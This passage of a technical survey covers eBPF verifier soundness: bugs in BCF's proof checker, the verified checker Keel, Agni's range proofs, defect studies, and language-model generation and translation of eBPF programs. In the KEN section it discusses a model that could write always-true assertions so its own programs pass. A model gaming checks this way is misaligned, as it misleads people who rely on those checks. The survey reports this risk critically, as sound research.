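The unchecked steps made up 7.2% of all the steps in the certificates for 361 of BCF's test programs. One of them is among steps 3 to 22 for the 800-byte buffer. The conclusion there is true, but BCF's checker hadn't established it.

One of the unsound rules simplifies a comparison between two products that share a factor a. For ordinary integers, y·a < x·a is true exactly when

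- y and x are different,
- a is not zero, and
- y < x and a > 0 are either both true or both false.

Multiplying y and x by a positive number keeps their order, and multiplying them by a negative number reverses it. The rule is useful because it replaces multiplication, which is difficult for solvers, with simple comparisons.

But machine words have a limited width. A signed 8-bit number runs from −128 to 127. If y = 64, x = 0 and a = 2, the product y·a should be 128, but in 8 bits it wraps around to −128, and −128 < 0 is true. On the other side of the rule, 64 < 0 is false and 2 > 0 is true, so the third condition fails. The rule therefore equates a true statement with a false one.

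The remedy is to require the multiplication to use at least w + v bits, where y has w bits and a has v bits. Two 8-bit numbers need 16 bits because their largest product, −128 × −128, is 16,384, and the largest signed 15-bit number is 16,383. BCF's checker lacked this condition, and Cai and colleagues noticed only when their proof of the rule failed.

They confirmed the problem by preparing false certificates that a kernel with BCF's checker accepted. An attacker could have used such a certificate to load an unsafe program. Sun's proposal enables BCF only for privileged users, which would have limited who could try this.

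Sun's tests probably missed these bugs because they used certificates that cvc5 had generated, and a solver designed to produce correct proofs rarely produces the strange inputs that an attacker would look for.

### Keel, a proof checker with its own proof

Keel, by Cai and colleagues, is a replacement for BCF's checker that reads the same certificates. Its guarantees rest on three theorems, which Lean has checked:

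- Soundness: if the checker accepts a certificate for "P and not C", no values make that formula true.
- Safe implementation: the C code never does anything that the C language leaves undefined, such as reading outside an array. It leaves the rest of the kernel's memory unchanged, frees all the memory it allocates, and accepts a certificate only if the checker in the first theorem would.
- Limited cost: the time and memory it uses are at most proportional to the size of the formula and certificate.

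Cai and colleagues prove soundness by induction on the steps of a certificate. For each of the 50 rules, they show that if the earlier conclusions are true for all values that satisfy the original formula, the rule's conclusion is too. Every step of an accepted certificate is therefore true for all such values. The last step is a contradiction, which is true for no values, so no values can satisfy the formula.

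They stored 164 rewriting rules, including the one about products, in a table separate from the checker. Each rule has its own proof, and a general theorem shows that the checker applies any sound rule correctly. To test this arrangement, they added 13 more rules, which took 633 lines of Lean and required no changes to any C function.

Lean programs can't run inside the kernel because they depend on Lean's supporting software. Cai and colleagues therefore wrote the checker twice, once as a simple Lean program that they could prove sound and once in EmbC, a small subset of C whose meaning they defined in Lean. They got the second theorem by proving that the EmbC version accepts nothing that the simple version rejects. The proof also covers awkward cases, such as the kernel running out of memory partway through.

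Keel limits the time and memory used to check a certificate because a short certificate can describe a huge expression. If each term is the sum of two copies of the previous one, 40 terms describe an expression with 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, copies of the first. A checker that visited every copy would hang. Keel starts with a time budget and a memory budget, and subtracts from them before any operation whose time or memory use depends on the input. If either budget runs out, it rejects the certificate. No certificate in the tests exhausted either budget, and removing the budgets made the ten largest only 2% faster to check.

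The theorems don't limit false rejections, so the evidence that Keel is useful has to come from tests. Keel gave the same verdict as BCF's checker on all 1,588 program files. Of 1,891 separate certificates, it accepted the 1,522 that BCF's checker accepted and another 16 valid ones that BCF's checker couldn't handle.

Keel was also faster than BCF's checker, by a factor of 1.3 in total time inside the kernel. On 98.6% of certificates the two were almost equal, at about 12 to 13 microseconds. On the larger ones, Keel took a median of 55 microseconds and BCF's checker took 110. Cai and colleagues attribute most of the difference to Keel storing each expression only once, which lets it test whether two expressions are equal by comparing their positions. Keel uses somewhat more memory, with a peak of 13 kilobytes on the median certificate compared with 10 for BCF.

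Keel's proofs are roughly ten times as long as its C code. The C code has about 6,600 lines, the proof linking it to the simple Lean program has 52,398, and the proof about cost has 12,863. Cai and colleagues used Claude Code and Gemini 4 Argon to help write the proofs, the checker and the C code, but set the goals and chose the theorems themselves.

Several things remain trusted:

- the part of the eBPF verifier that builds "P and not C",
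- the definitions of machine arithmetic and of EmbC,
- the description of the kernel functions that Keel calls,
- a 268-line program that prints EmbC as C, and
- the C compiler.

Cai and colleagues leave Lean itself off their list, but it belongs there. To make the definition of EmbC more credible, they also proved that it agrees with an established formal definition of C.

The first item is the most worrying because if the verifier leaves out an instruction or records it wrongly, the formula no longer describes the program, and a valid certificate proves the wrong thing. BCF's proposed changes touch almost 1,400 lines of the verifier's main file, mostly to build these formulas, and Keel's proofs cover none of these changes.

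### Moving the whole proof out of the kernel

BCF leaves most of the checking to the existing verifier, which still simulates loops one iteration at a time. A proof about one buffer doesn't help a program that reaches the limit of one million instructions. Other systems give the kernel a proof of the whole program.

In *VEP* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2025), programmers annotate their C code with conditions that hold at particular points, such as loop invariants. A verifier in user space checks the annotated program with an SMT solver and produces proofs. A compiler then translates the code, annotations and proofs together into bytecode, and a small checker in the kernel verifies the result. The proof that x is at most 100 after the single instruction x = x + 1, if it was below 100 before, takes 138 lines.

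Checking the C code first helps the programmer, though it isn't needed to protect the kernel. Errors refer to lines of C instead of bytecode, which the compiler may have rearranged beyond recognition. Wu and colleagues give the example of a function that writes 20 bytes into a one-byte array. If the compiler places an unused 20-byte array next to it, the bytecode may do no harm. Linux 5.10 accepted the program, but Linux 5.15 rejected it. VEP rejects it at the C stage because its safety depends on where the compiler places the arrays.

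Programmers can also add optional annotations about what the program should compute, and VEP will check them. VEP generates some annotations itself. Wu and colleagues found that these were often enough, but complex programs still need annotations written by hand.

Wu and colleagues say that only the checker in the kernel is trusted. That is true of VEP's own three parts, since a mistake in the C verifier or the compiler would produce a proof that doesn't fit the bytecode. But the guarantee also depends on the descriptions of the kernel functions that programs call, and on the just-in-time compiler that turns the checked bytecode into machine code. Wu and colleagues also say that nobody could trick the checker by altering a proof, and compare this to turning a proof of 0 = 0 into a proof of 0 = 1. That holds if the checker is correct, but the same reasoning applied to BCF, whose certificates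 also consist of cvc5-style steps, and its checker had 13 bugs.

*A Flow-Sensitive Refinement Type System for Verifying eBPF Programs* (Hamza and Zavalia, 2025) presents VeRefine, a tool meant to spare programmers from writing the annotations. It generates the certificate in user space by inferring types that also carry facts about values. Only the certificate checker has to be trusted. VeRefine outperformed PREVAIL on most of the industrial programs in the paper's tests.

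A proposal for the 2026 Linux Plumbers Conference goes further in simplifying the checker. Fink (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF*, describes a certificate language designed only for eBPF, with a fixed set of reasoning steps and limits on the size of certificates. For a loop that reads a packet, the certificate might supply an invariant relating the loop counter, the current position and the end of the packet. The checker confirms that the invariant holds and that it makes every read safe. It does this once, whether the loop runs ten times or four billion. (A proof that the loop ends also needs something like the variant from the first section.)

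Fink's group at the Technical University of Munich has a prototype for some eBPF programs, and early results suggest that it does best on large ones, where the existing verifier has to explore many paths. The restricted language should make the checker simpler, but the checker also depends on a complete written policy of what each instruction and kernel function requires and guarantees, and this policy becomes part of the trusted computing base. Those rules are now spread through the verifier's code. Someone would have to write them down correctly and update them whenever eBPF changes, and Fink considers it an open question whether this is possible.

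*Rex* (2025) relies on a safe language instead of a proof about each program. Programmers write kernel extensions in safe Rust, the part of Rust whose rules prevent memory errors, and call the kernel only through a library that Rex provides. The language should then guarantee most of what the verifier would have checked. A small runtime works alongside the extension to handle errors, limit stack use and make sure that the extension stops.

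Like Java, Rust would accept the 800-byte program and check the second write at run time. Rex is meant to close what its developers call the "language-verifier gap", in which the verifier rejects a program that obeys all the rules of its language.

Rex's drawback is a larger trusted computing base, which includes the Rust compiler, the library and the runtime. Part of the library can't be written in safe Rust because it calls kernel functions written in C. In proof-carrying systems, the kernel checks the bytecode itself, so it should reject bytecode that a compiler bug has made unsafe. With Rex, the same bug could put unsafe code into the kernel. The kernel also can't determine from machine code whether it was compiled from safe Rust, so a trusted party has to vouch for that.

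## Errors in the verifier and in what it relies on

A checker's guarantees depend on its own code, which has bugs too. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in BCF's proof checker, which has about 5,000 lines. The eBPF verifier is several times as long and changes with almost every kernel release. The verifier also doesn't check the compiler that then translates the programs it accepts, or the kernel functions those programs call.

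### Ten years of fixed defects

Chen, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *eBPF Security in the Wild*, collected 2,766 eBPF defects from the years 2016 to 2025 and sorted them by component:

| Component | Defects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime (maps, kernel functions and everything else a running program uses) | 1,851 | 66.9% |
| Verifier | 520 | 18.8% |
| Just-in-time compiler | 222 | 8.0% |
| User-space tools | 172 | 6.2% |

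(The four counts add up to 2,765, one short of the stated total.)

The verifier accounts for about one fixed defect a week. Some of these defects were ordinary programming errors in its code, and developers may have fixed others before any release, so this figure is not the rate at which the verifier accepts unsafe programs.

The collection started from 11,388 records from the kernel's commit history, a public vulnerability database, and the reports of syzbot, an automated testing service. Scripts selected the relevant records, and two researchers reviewed the unclear ones. In a check of 600 random entries from the final set, 96.7% were correct.

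Kernel bug fixes supplied 88.2% of the entries, so the collection mostly shows bugs that people found and repaired. It omits defects nobody has noticed, and a component that gets more testing will appear to have more bugs. The runtime also has far more code than the verifier. The counts therefore can't show which component has the most bugs per line, or how likely the next accepted program is to be unsafe.

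Chen and colleagues examined 642 of the defects more closely, including 114 in the verifier:

- 30 in its reasoning about numbers and ranges
- 29 in its reasoning about pointers and types
- 21 in how it merges, prunes or patches states
- 20 in the general implementation
- 14 in its assumptions about what kernel functions do

These proportions are approximate because the sample left out rare kinds of defect and took at least 50 cases of each kind it included.

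One of the pointer errors involved the rule that a program must test a pointer that could be null before doing arithmetic on it. The verifier enforced this rule with a list of pointer types on which arithmetic was forbidden. Linux 5.8 introduced a new type, and nobody added it to the list. The verifier's description of a register could then differ from its real value.

### Soundness for one operation

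The part of the verifier that tracks numbers has the correctness condition that is easiest to state precisely. The range it computes must contain every possible result. For example, 4-bit numbers run from 0 to 15 and wrap around. If x is in [2, 4] and y is in [5, 6], adding the endpoints gives [7, 10], which contains every possible sum. If x is in [9, 12] and y is in [2, 5], the endpoints add to 11 and 17, and 17 wraps around to 1. The range [11, 1] is empty, although the real sums are 11 to 15, 0 and 1. The kernel's code therefore tests for wrapping and returns the full range if it finds any.

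Let A and B be the input ranges and A ⊕ B the range that the verifier computes. The operation is sound if

for all A and B, and all x in A and y in B, x + y is in A ⊕ B.

An SMT solver can check this by searching for a violation, which consists of ranges A and B and numbers x in A and y in B such that x + y is outside A ⊕ B. The six unknowns in the query are x, y and the four endpoints of the ranges.

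*Verifying the Verifier* (Vishwanathan, Shachnai and colleagues, 2023) presents Agni, a tool that checks this condition for the kernel's own C code. Agni requires x and y to fit all five descriptions of their registers (four ranges and a tnum) and checks that the result fits all five descriptions of the output.

For conditional jumps, which only narrow the descriptions, Agni checks that the descriptions on each path still contain every number that would lead a program down that path.

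The kernel's code computes the five descriptions together. For a bitwise AND, it takes the smallest unsigned value from the result's tnum and the largest from the ranges of the two inputs. Checking each description separately would be easier, but a proof about ranges alone, or tnums alone, wouldn't cover this computation.

### From C code to a formula

Agni uses the LLVM compiler to translate the verifier's C code into simple instructions. It fixes the operation, for example a 32-bit OR, so that LLVM can delete the code that only other operations need, and it replaces each function call with the function's body. This leaves a single function that takes the descriptions of two registers, ten numbers for each, and updates them.

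The function has no loops, so Agni can turn each instruction into an equation. An instruction that adds 3 to v becomes w = v + 3, where w is a new unknown. Where two paths through the code meet, the formula selects the value from the path the inputs take. Agni then adds the negated soundness condition and gives the whole formula to the solver Z3.

Agni generates its formulas from the kernel's source code, so nobody has to write them by hand for each version. It covers 36 instructions. It leaves out multiplication because the solver couldn't finish those formulas, and the researchers checked multiplication only on 8-bit numbers. Errors in LLVM, Z3 or Agni's own translation could invalidate a result.

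Every kernel version tested failed the condition, including 5.19, the newest at the time. The six failures in 5.19 were in the 32-bit and 64-bit versions of AND, OR and XOR. *Fixing Latent Unsound Abstract Operators in the eBPF Verifier* (Shachnai, Vishwanathan and colleagues, 2024) traced them to code that copies unsigned bounds into the signed range.

The same mistake can occur with 4-bit numbers, whose signed values run from −8 to 7. Suppose each input of an AND has the signed range [0, 7] and the unsigned range [0, 15]. Together these allow only the numbers 0 to 7, so the unsigned range is wider than necessary. If the tnums contain no information, the code computes the unsigned range [0, 15] for the result. It then copies those bounds into the signed range, because neither input can be negative. But the 4-bit pattern for 15 is −1 as a signed number, so the signed range becomes [0, −1],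 which is empty.

No program could trigger this error, because the verifier's tightening step, which all operations share, would already have reduced [0, 15] to [0, 7]. Vishwanathan and colleagues therefore limited the condition to inputs that have been through the shared step. They also confirmed that the step leaves a program's initial descriptions unchanged, so the limited condition still covers the program's first instruction.

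With this change, all the tested kernels newer than 5.13 passed. Older ones still failed, and the failures included 27 previously unknown bugs that developers had since removed with patches for other problems.

### Short programs that expose an error

A failed check gives descriptions and numbers that violate the condition, but a real program might never reach those descriptions. Each value in a program starts as either exactly known or completely unknown, and the program's instructions determine which descriptions it can reach.

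Agni searches for a program that reaches the violation. It lists the instruction sequences that end with the faulty operation, starting with sequences of length one, and uses the solver to choose the operands. Unlike CEGIS, it does not need a counterexample loop for each sequence, because one program and one input are enough and a single query can find both.

The search found such a witness, at most three instructions long, for about 97% of the violations. It found none for 11 violations in versions 4.14 and 5.5. Those might need a longer program, since the search timed out at four instructions, or no program might reach them. When the researchers ran witnesses for previously unknown bugs on the affected kernels, the results matched the solver's predictions in every case they checked. A developer can also use a witness to test the repair.

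### Solving time

Agni needed about two and a half hours to check Linux 4.14, but later versions took much longer. Shachnai and colleagues reported these times for the original method and for a new one that splits the problem in two:

| Kernel version | Whole operation at once | Split in two |
|---|---|---|
| 4.14 | about 2.5 hours | under 5 minutes |
| 5.9 | about 4 hours | under 5 minutes |
| 5.13 | about 10 hours | under 5 minutes |
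| 5.19 and 6.3 | about 36 hours | under 15 minutes |
| 6.4 to 6.7 | timed out | under 15 minutes |
| 6.8 | timed out | under 30 minutes |

(Slides from a talk on Agni give "several weeks" for version 6.4 instead of a timeout.)

In their September 2024 talk, *Agni*, Vishwanathan, Shachnai and colleagues explained that the code for one operation is short, about 60 lines for AND. The shared tightening step is usually more complex, and developers kept making it more precise. The original method included this step in the formula for every operation, and a solver's running time tends to grow exponentially with the formula's size.

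The new method checks two conditions separately. The code for each operation must produce descriptions that fit every result, and the tightening step must never discard a number that fits all the descriptions it receives. The combination is sound if both conditions hold. It might still be sound if either fails, but the method can't prove it.

The six latent errors hindered the proof because the code for AND, OR and XOR was sound only together with the shared step. Shachnai and colleagues wrote a patch that copies the unsigned bounds only if they are still in the right order as signed numbers. In the 4-bit example, 0 and −1 are in the wrong order, so the patched code uses the full signed range instead. Linux adopted the patch in version 6.10. The patch fixed no error that a program could trigger, but it allowed the proof to be completed in minutes.

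By September 2024, Agni had run daily for a month on three main versions of the kernel source. Solving times were already rising again, and the team was considering splitting the tightening step into smaller parts. According to Rutgers University's *Verifying the eBPF Verifier in the Linux Kernel with Agni*, last updated in October 2025, the tool is now part of the kernel's automated testing.

The proofs have since been extended to version 7.1-rc1. They don't automatically cover the circular ranges that Zingerman contributed in April 2026, because those ranges need a new definition of which numbers a description contains.

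### What the proofs left out

Agni's condition applies to all numbers that fit a register's descriptions. If the descriptions contradict each other, no number fits them, so the condition holds automatically. According to Vishwanathan and colleagues (2026), this is why earlier soundness proofs missed a problem that had caused bug reports for more than three years.

The contradictions cause false rejections and can use up the verifier's instruction limit on impossible paths, but they don't make accepted programs unsafe. Developers had dealt with individual cases in patches from version 5.19 to 7.1. The researchers developed their own, complete check and used Lean and Z3 to prove that its central function is correct.

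### Comparing the verifier with a specification

Formal proofs cover only part of the verifier, so researchers also look for errors by fuzzing, or running the verifier on large numbers of generated programs. To detect wrong verdicts, earlier fuzzers ran the programs that the verifier accepted and checked for memory errors or values outside the ranges the verifier predicted. They couldn't find false rejections, because a rejected program never runs.

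*eBPF Misbehavior Detection* (Lyu, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2025) specifies what each eBPF instruction requires and does, along with five safety properties. The paper's fuzzer, Veritas, uses an SMT solver to check whether a generated program meets the specification, then compares the answer with the verifier's result. The solver works with exact values instead of ranges, which is slower but avoids the verifier's approximations.

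The paper's abstract reports 13 bugs. The introduction reports 15, of which developers had acknowledged 12 and fixed 8. The bugs had four kinds of cause:

- Imprecise descriptions: the verifier didn't apply the result of a bounds check to a number's copy on the stack, because the copy wasn't aligned to eight bytes. It then rejected a safe array access, which cost developers hours of debugging.
- Inconsistent rules: it accepted an atomic AND on a pointer but rejected an ordinary AND, although both carry the same risk.
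- Missing checks: it didn't confirm that a loop's counter was in the protected memory that the kernel function expected, so a program with an endless loop could pass.
- Faulty shortcuts: it treated some unwritten stack bytes as known numbers, which is permissible only for programs with the right to read kernel data. It did this for other programs too, which could reveal kernel addresses.

The last two examples are false acceptances, and neither would necessarily cause a memory error that an ordinary fuzzer could detect. They also fall outside the range analysis that Agni checks. But Veritas can't prove that no errors remain, and a disagreement between the specification and the kernel verifier doesn't show which is wrong. If the specification omits a rule that the kernel's developers also overlooked, the two verdicts will agree.

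### Helpers, compilers and processors

Even a perfect verifier would check only the program's own instructions. Programs rely on helper functions, which are ordinary kernel code that the verifier doesn't analyse. The verifier checks the arguments of each call and assumes the function behaves as described.

*Kernel extension verification is untenable* (Jia, Sahu and colleagues, 2023) counts 249 helpers in Linux 5.18. Some are simple, such as one that returns the current process's ID. But 52.2% of them call at least 30 other kernel functions, directly or indirectly, 34.5% call at least 500, and one calls more than 4,800. These are lower bounds, because the count left out calls through function pointers. About 50 new helpers were added every two years.

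The same researchers searched the kernel's history for security fixes from 2021 and 2022 and found 18 in helpers and 22 in the verifier. They also demonstrated two failures triggered by programs the verifier had accepted. In one, the kernel crashed when a helper used a null pointer inside a larger argument. The verifier had checked the argument but not the pointers it contained.

The second program used a helper that repeats a piece of code. The verifier correctly established that the program would end, but it doesn't limit how long a program can run. The researchers let the program run for 800 seconds, long enough to disrupt the kernel, and calculated that a longer version could run for millions of years.

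An error in the just-in-time compiler's translation can also change what a verified program does. Of the 642 defects that Chen and colleagues examined, 54 were in this compiler. Twenty of those came from choosing or encoding the wrong machine instruction, and 12 came from misunderstanding the rules of a particular processor type.

The processor can also do things that the program's instructions don't describe. In speculative execution, it saves time by predicting which way a branch will go and starting on that path before the branch condition has been computed. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces can remain in its caches, and an attacker can sometimes use them to work out secret data.

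A verifier bug may matter even if it affects only a path that no normal run can take, because a processor could start down that path speculatively. Vishwanathan and colleagues say Agni missed one such bug, found in about 2023, because it affected only a branch whose condition was always false. Agni now has an optional setting that checks both sides of such branches. The verifier has separate checks for speculative execution, which Agni's main proofs don't cover.

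### Whether kernel verification is untenable

Jia and colleagues argue that Linux should stop relying on the verifier. They say it rejects so many useful programs that developers keep adding helper functions to do what the programs can't, and that each helper adds unverified code. A stricter verifier could therefore make the kernel less safe.

This argument is convincing for some helpers, such as the one for loops, which mainly makes up for the verifier's limits. It is weaker for helpers that look up a network connection or read a kernel data structure, since any kernel extension needs a way to do this. The paper doesn't estimate how many helpers are in each group, though its argument depends heavily on that number.

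The paper also claims that static checking of bytecode "inevitably admits unsafe code". Rice's theorem doesn't support this. It implies that a checker that always gives an answer must make some mistakes, but they can all be false rejections. Agni's proofs show that at least the range analysis can be sound in a working kernel, even while its developers keep changing it.

Such proofs cover only a small part of the problem so far. The range analysis was about 2,100 lines in Linux 5.19, while Lyu and colleagues put the whole verifier at about 20,000 lines in 2025. Errors in reasoning about numbers and ranges account for 30 of the 642 defects in Chen and colleagues' sample, or just under 5%. Proofs about pointers, pruning and the compiler would help further, but would still not cover the runtime.

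Jia and colleagues propose writing extensions in safe Rust and enforcing the remaining rules at run time, much as Rex does. The verifier accepted the 800-second program, but a timer would have stopped it.

The researchers acknowledge that cleaning up after a stopped program is difficult. Rust's usual cleanup method can fail partway, may need to allocate memory when none is available, and can run code that the program's author wrote. The proposal wouldn't remove most of the runtime's defects. Helpers themselves account for 58 defects in the sample. The largest group, 135 defects, came from parts of the kernel using the same data at the same time, and another 100 were flaws elsewhere in the kernel that eBPF exposed. A Rust extension that called the same kernel code could run into many of the defects in these last two groups.

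Another response is to restrict who can load programs. Jia and colleagues report that kernel developers have rejected uses that would let unprivileged users load eBPF programs, partly because the developers don't trust the verifier enough. In the design Jia and colleagues propose, the kernel would accept only extensions signed by a trusted compiler.

Restricting who can load programs makes it harder for an attacker to exploit a false acceptance, but it doesn't prevent mistakes in the programs administrators load. Administrators also load programs they didn't write, including ones from outside companies or language models. Their permission to load a program isn't evidence that the program is safe, so they still depend on the verifier to catch its errors.

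## Kernel extensions written by language models

A system that generates eBPF programs can rely on the kernel's verifier to reject unsafe ones. It still has to find programs that the verifier accepts, and it needs another way to check whether they do what was intended.

### Searching for faster bytecode

*Synthesizing Safe and Efficient Kernel Extensions for Packet Processing* (Xu, Wong and colleagues, 2021) presents K2, a compiler that uses random search instead of a language model. K2 starts from a working eBPF program and looks for a smaller or faster one that behaves the same way. The original program is the specification, so K2 preserves any bugs in it.

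K2 makes random changes to the bytecode and scores each result on its estimated speed, its safety, and how closely its outputs match the original's. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, because reaching a better program may require passing through worse ones. For example, a program might use two instructions to zero two neighboring four-byte stack slots when a single eight-byte write would do. If K2 deletes one of the writes first, the program is wrong until another change widens the remaining one. A search that kept only improvements would reject the deletion.

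K2 first runs a candidate on a stored list of inputs. If the outputs all match those of the original program, an SMT solver searches for an input on which the two programs differ. As in CEGIS, K2 adds any such counterexample to the list. Xu and colleagues report that techniques specific to eBPF sped up these equivalence checks by six orders of magnitude.

On programs from Cilium, Facebook and the Linux kernel, K2's code was 6% to 26% smaller than the best code from clang, a standard C compiler. Average packet latency fell by 1.36% to 55.03%, and throughput rose by at most 4.75%. The largest latency gains may come from heavily loaded machines, where a small increase in speed can shorten a queue considerably. Xu and colleagues also report that K2 can't optimize programs of more than 200 instructions within about a minute, and that its speed estimate is a weak predictor of real latency.

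K2 also has its own safety checks, which its developers must keep consistent with the kernel's. Solleza, Adam and colleagues (2025) point out in *Kernel Extension DSLs Should Be Verifier-Safe!* that such a model of the verifier is always approximate, because the verifier's rules have no full specification. The kernel can therefore still reject a program that passes K2's checks.

### From an English request to a program

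Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *KEN*, used GPT-4 to write eBPF programs from requests in English. They published a shorter account at a workshop as *Kgent* (2024). The procedure has five steps:

1. GPT-4 writes a program in bpftrace, a scripting language that compiles to eBPF.
2. GPT-4 adds conditions to the program. "Assume" statements describe the inputs, and "assert" statements describe what the program must achieve.
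3. A symbolic checker runs the program on unknowns instead of numbers and uses an SMT solver to look for a case that satisfies the assumptions but violates an assertion.
4. The kernel's verifier checks that the program is safe.
5. If either check fails, the error message goes into the next prompt. After three failed attempts, the system asks the user for more information.

Zheng and colleagues tried 40 requests ten times each and judged the resulting programs by hand. The last column below follows from the other figures:

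| System | Correct | Accepted but wrong | No program accepted | Wrong, as a share of accepted programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, one attempt, kernel verifier only | 30% | 2.5% | 67.5% | 7.7% |
| With error messages fed back | 60% | 7.5% | 32.5% | 11.1% |
| With conditions and symbolic checker | 77.5% | 5% | 17.5% | 6.1% |
| With example programs as well (KEN) | 80% | 2.5% | 17.5% | 3.0% |

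Feeding errors back to the model doubled the number of correct programs but tripled the number of incorrect programs that the system accepted. Repeated attempts to satisfy the kernel's verifier can produce a program that is safe but does the wrong job. The conditions then reduced the number of incorrect programs accepted, though the final rate of 2.5% represents a single request out of 40.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because the experiments used GPT-4 as of September 2023. They also apply only to bpftrace scripts. The symbolic checker rarely finished on eBPF programs written in C.

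Zheng and colleagues' explanatory example shows why conditions written by the model that wrote the program are weak evidence of correctness. A user asks for a program that reports attempts to open TCP connections over IPv4 and IPv6 and prints the port numbers in "host byte order". Networks send the high-order byte of a port number first, while most processors store the low-order byte first, so a program may have to swap the two. GPT-4's first program swapped the bytes of neither the source port nor the destination port. The program's assertions required both swaps, so the symbolic checker rejected it. The second program made both swaps and passed every check.

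The repaired program, which Zheng and colleagues present as correct, prints the wrong source port. Linux stores only the destination port in network order. The source port is already in host order, so the first program printed it correctly. After the repair, a source port of 50000 would appear as 20675. The program also formats every address as IPv4, although the request included IPv6, and no assertion checks for this.

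When a model misunderstands the kernel, it can put the same mistake into the program and the conditions it is checked against, and the checker then confirms only that the two agree. Suppose a model misreads one request in ten. If someone else wrote the conditions and independently misread one in ten, both would misread only about one request in a hundred. If the model writes the conditions itself and repeats its misreading, the check catches none of these errors.

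A model could also write assertions that are always true, or assumptions that exclude the difficult cases. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that this could make every program pass, and cite the low rate of wrongly accepted programs as evidence that it didn't happen. That evidence comes from their manual inspection, which an ordinary user wouldn't have. Conditions can still help when the same model wrote the program, because a disagreement between the two often reveals a mistake in one of them.

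### What a generator learns from a rejection

Error messages from the kernel's verifier often contain little information about how to repair a program. Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*, reproduced 235 rejections from Stack Overflow, GitHub and the kernel's own tests. In 47% of them, the kernel returned only EINVAL, a generic error code for an invalid argument.

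The verifier's log has more detail, but its final line can also be ambiguous. The most common final line reports that the program used a "scalar", an ordinary number, as an address. It appeared in 28 cases, with nine different causes. In one case, the programmer had built an address from an offset and forgotten to add the start of the packet. In another, the programmer had derived a pointer correctly and checked it against the end of the packet, but the compiler merged two branches in a way that kept the verifier from recognizing the pointer. The fix was to change the compiler's output without changing the program's logic. A language model given only the final line may try to repair correct code.

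The program had a bug in 191 of the 235 cases. In the other 44 (19%), the source code was correct and the problem was in the compiler, the environment or the verifier. The collection includes only problems that people reported or wrote tests for, and that Zheng and colleagues could reproduce, so the share of false rejections among all rejections may differ.

The tool bpfix reads the verifier's full log, which includes a description of the registers after each instruction. If the verifier required a register to hold a pointer, for example, bpfix looks for the last instruction where the register held one and the point where it no longer did. It then prints the relevant source lines and suggests how to restore the property the verifier requires.

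Zheng and colleagues tested three language models on 75 repair tasks, giving them either the raw log or bpfix's diagnosis. A repair counted only if the program loaded and passed tests of its behavior. The models repaired the following numbers of programs:

| Model | Raw log, one attempt | bpfix, one attempt | Raw log, with a retry | bpfix, with a retry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 27B | 22 | 38 | 30 | 44 |
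| GLM 5.2 | 28 | 38 | 47 | 52 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0 | 8 | 0 | 10 |

The diagnosis helped all three models. For GLM 5.2, however, allowing one retry cut the diagnosis's advantage from ten programs to five, so better explanations may matter less for a system that can try many times.

Many of the failed repairs passed the verifier. When GLM 5.2 had one attempt and the raw log, the kernel accepted 64 of its 75 programs, but 36 of those failed the behavioral tests. With bpfix, the kernel accepted 69 and 31 failed the tests. The verifier gives no feedback on these failures because the programs are safe.

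Developers built the verifier to keep unsafe programs out of the kernel, and it can do that without giving a reason for each rejection. Unlike the verifier in CEGIS, it doesn't give the generator an input that makes the program fail. When it rejects a safe program, no such input exists.

### Bugs that the verifier accepts

Dasu, Santra and colleagues (2026), in *HEIMDALL*, describe nine classes of bugs in eBPF programs that the kernel's verifier accepts. Five of the classes cover nine bugs that they found in published programs:

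- Unwritten memory: the tool bashreadline reports commands typed into a shell. It sends an 84-byte record even if the command is two letters long, and the unused bytes contain whatever was on the stack before.
- Ignored errors: the same tool doesn't check whether the kernel function that copies the command succeeded, so it may report a command that it never read.
- Wrong sizes: filetop copies 4,096 bytes for each filename, however short the name is. Biostacks makes the opposite mistake and copies 8 bytes of a 16-byte process name, so "systemd-journal" would appear as "systemd".
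- Confused codes: at one network hook, the number 2 means "let the packet pass". At another, it means "drop it". BMC, a caching system, used the first meaning at the second hook.
- Ordinary slips: Katran, Meta's load balancer, used = where it needed ==, so it overwrote a value instead of comparing it.

The other four classes include patterns from known verifier vulnerabilities that break memory safety. Linux loads itself at a random address to make attacks harder, and bashreadline and filetop leak data that reveals that address. Developers have fixed eight of the nine bugs. The unfixed bug is in BMC, whose developers have been inactive since 2021.

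Most of these bugs break rules that disappear when a compiler turns C into bytecode. For example, the bytecode for biostacks contains the number 8 but no record that the programmer meant the size of the whole name, so the verifier can confirm only that writing 8 bytes is safe.

### Translating C programs into Rust

Dasu and colleagues built Heimdall, a system that uses language models to translate eBPF programs from C into Rust. The translations use Aya, a Rust library whose functions prevent many of these mistakes. For example, its function for reading a process name takes no size argument and always returns the full 16 bytes.

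After the model writes a translation, Heimdall compiles it, loads it into the kernel's verifier, and checks that it doesn't bypass Aya's safer functions. It then runs the C and Rust bytecode on unknown inputs and uses an SMT solver to check whether the results can differ. The results include the return value, the contents of the program's maps, and any data it sends to user space.

Heimdall can't require the programs to behave identically, because a safe Rust program would then have to reproduce the leaks in the C version. It checks a weaker condition:

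for all inputs x, if every kernel function that the program calls succeeds on x, then C(x) = Rust(x).

The check also treats unwritten memory as zero, so a Rust program that clears the record in bashreadline can count as equivalent to the C program that doesn't.

If the solver finds a difference, a language model classifies it as a translation error or a bug in the C program. If it's a translation error, the counterexample guides the next attempt. If the model suspects a bug, Heimdall stops and a person decides. A wrong classification can waste time, but it can't make Heimdall approve a translation that failed the equivalence check.

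For 109 of 115 programs, agents running Claude Opus 4.6 produced translations that passed all the checks, at an average cost of $3.04 each. For the other six, the equivalence check exceeded its limits on at least part of each program, so it is unknown whether those translations are fully equivalent.

Dasu and colleagues also gave 51 of the programs to agents running four different models, with and without Heimdall:

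| | Without Heimdall | With Heimdall |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled | 51 with every model | 51 with every model |
| Accepted by the kernel | 36 to 49 | 51 with every model |
| Proved equivalent | 6 to 11 | 36 to 50 |

Heimdall had an advantage in this comparison because the other agents had no equivalence checker. Some equivalence failures may also matter little in practice, such as the 27.3% across all the experiments that came from keeping data in a different kind of storage. Even so, the gap between the last two rows is strong evidence that loading successfully is a poor indicator of a correct translation.

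The second row also suggests that uninformative rejections may not stop a capable agent that can keep trying. But these agents' task was easier than writing new programs, because the kernel already accepted the C versions.

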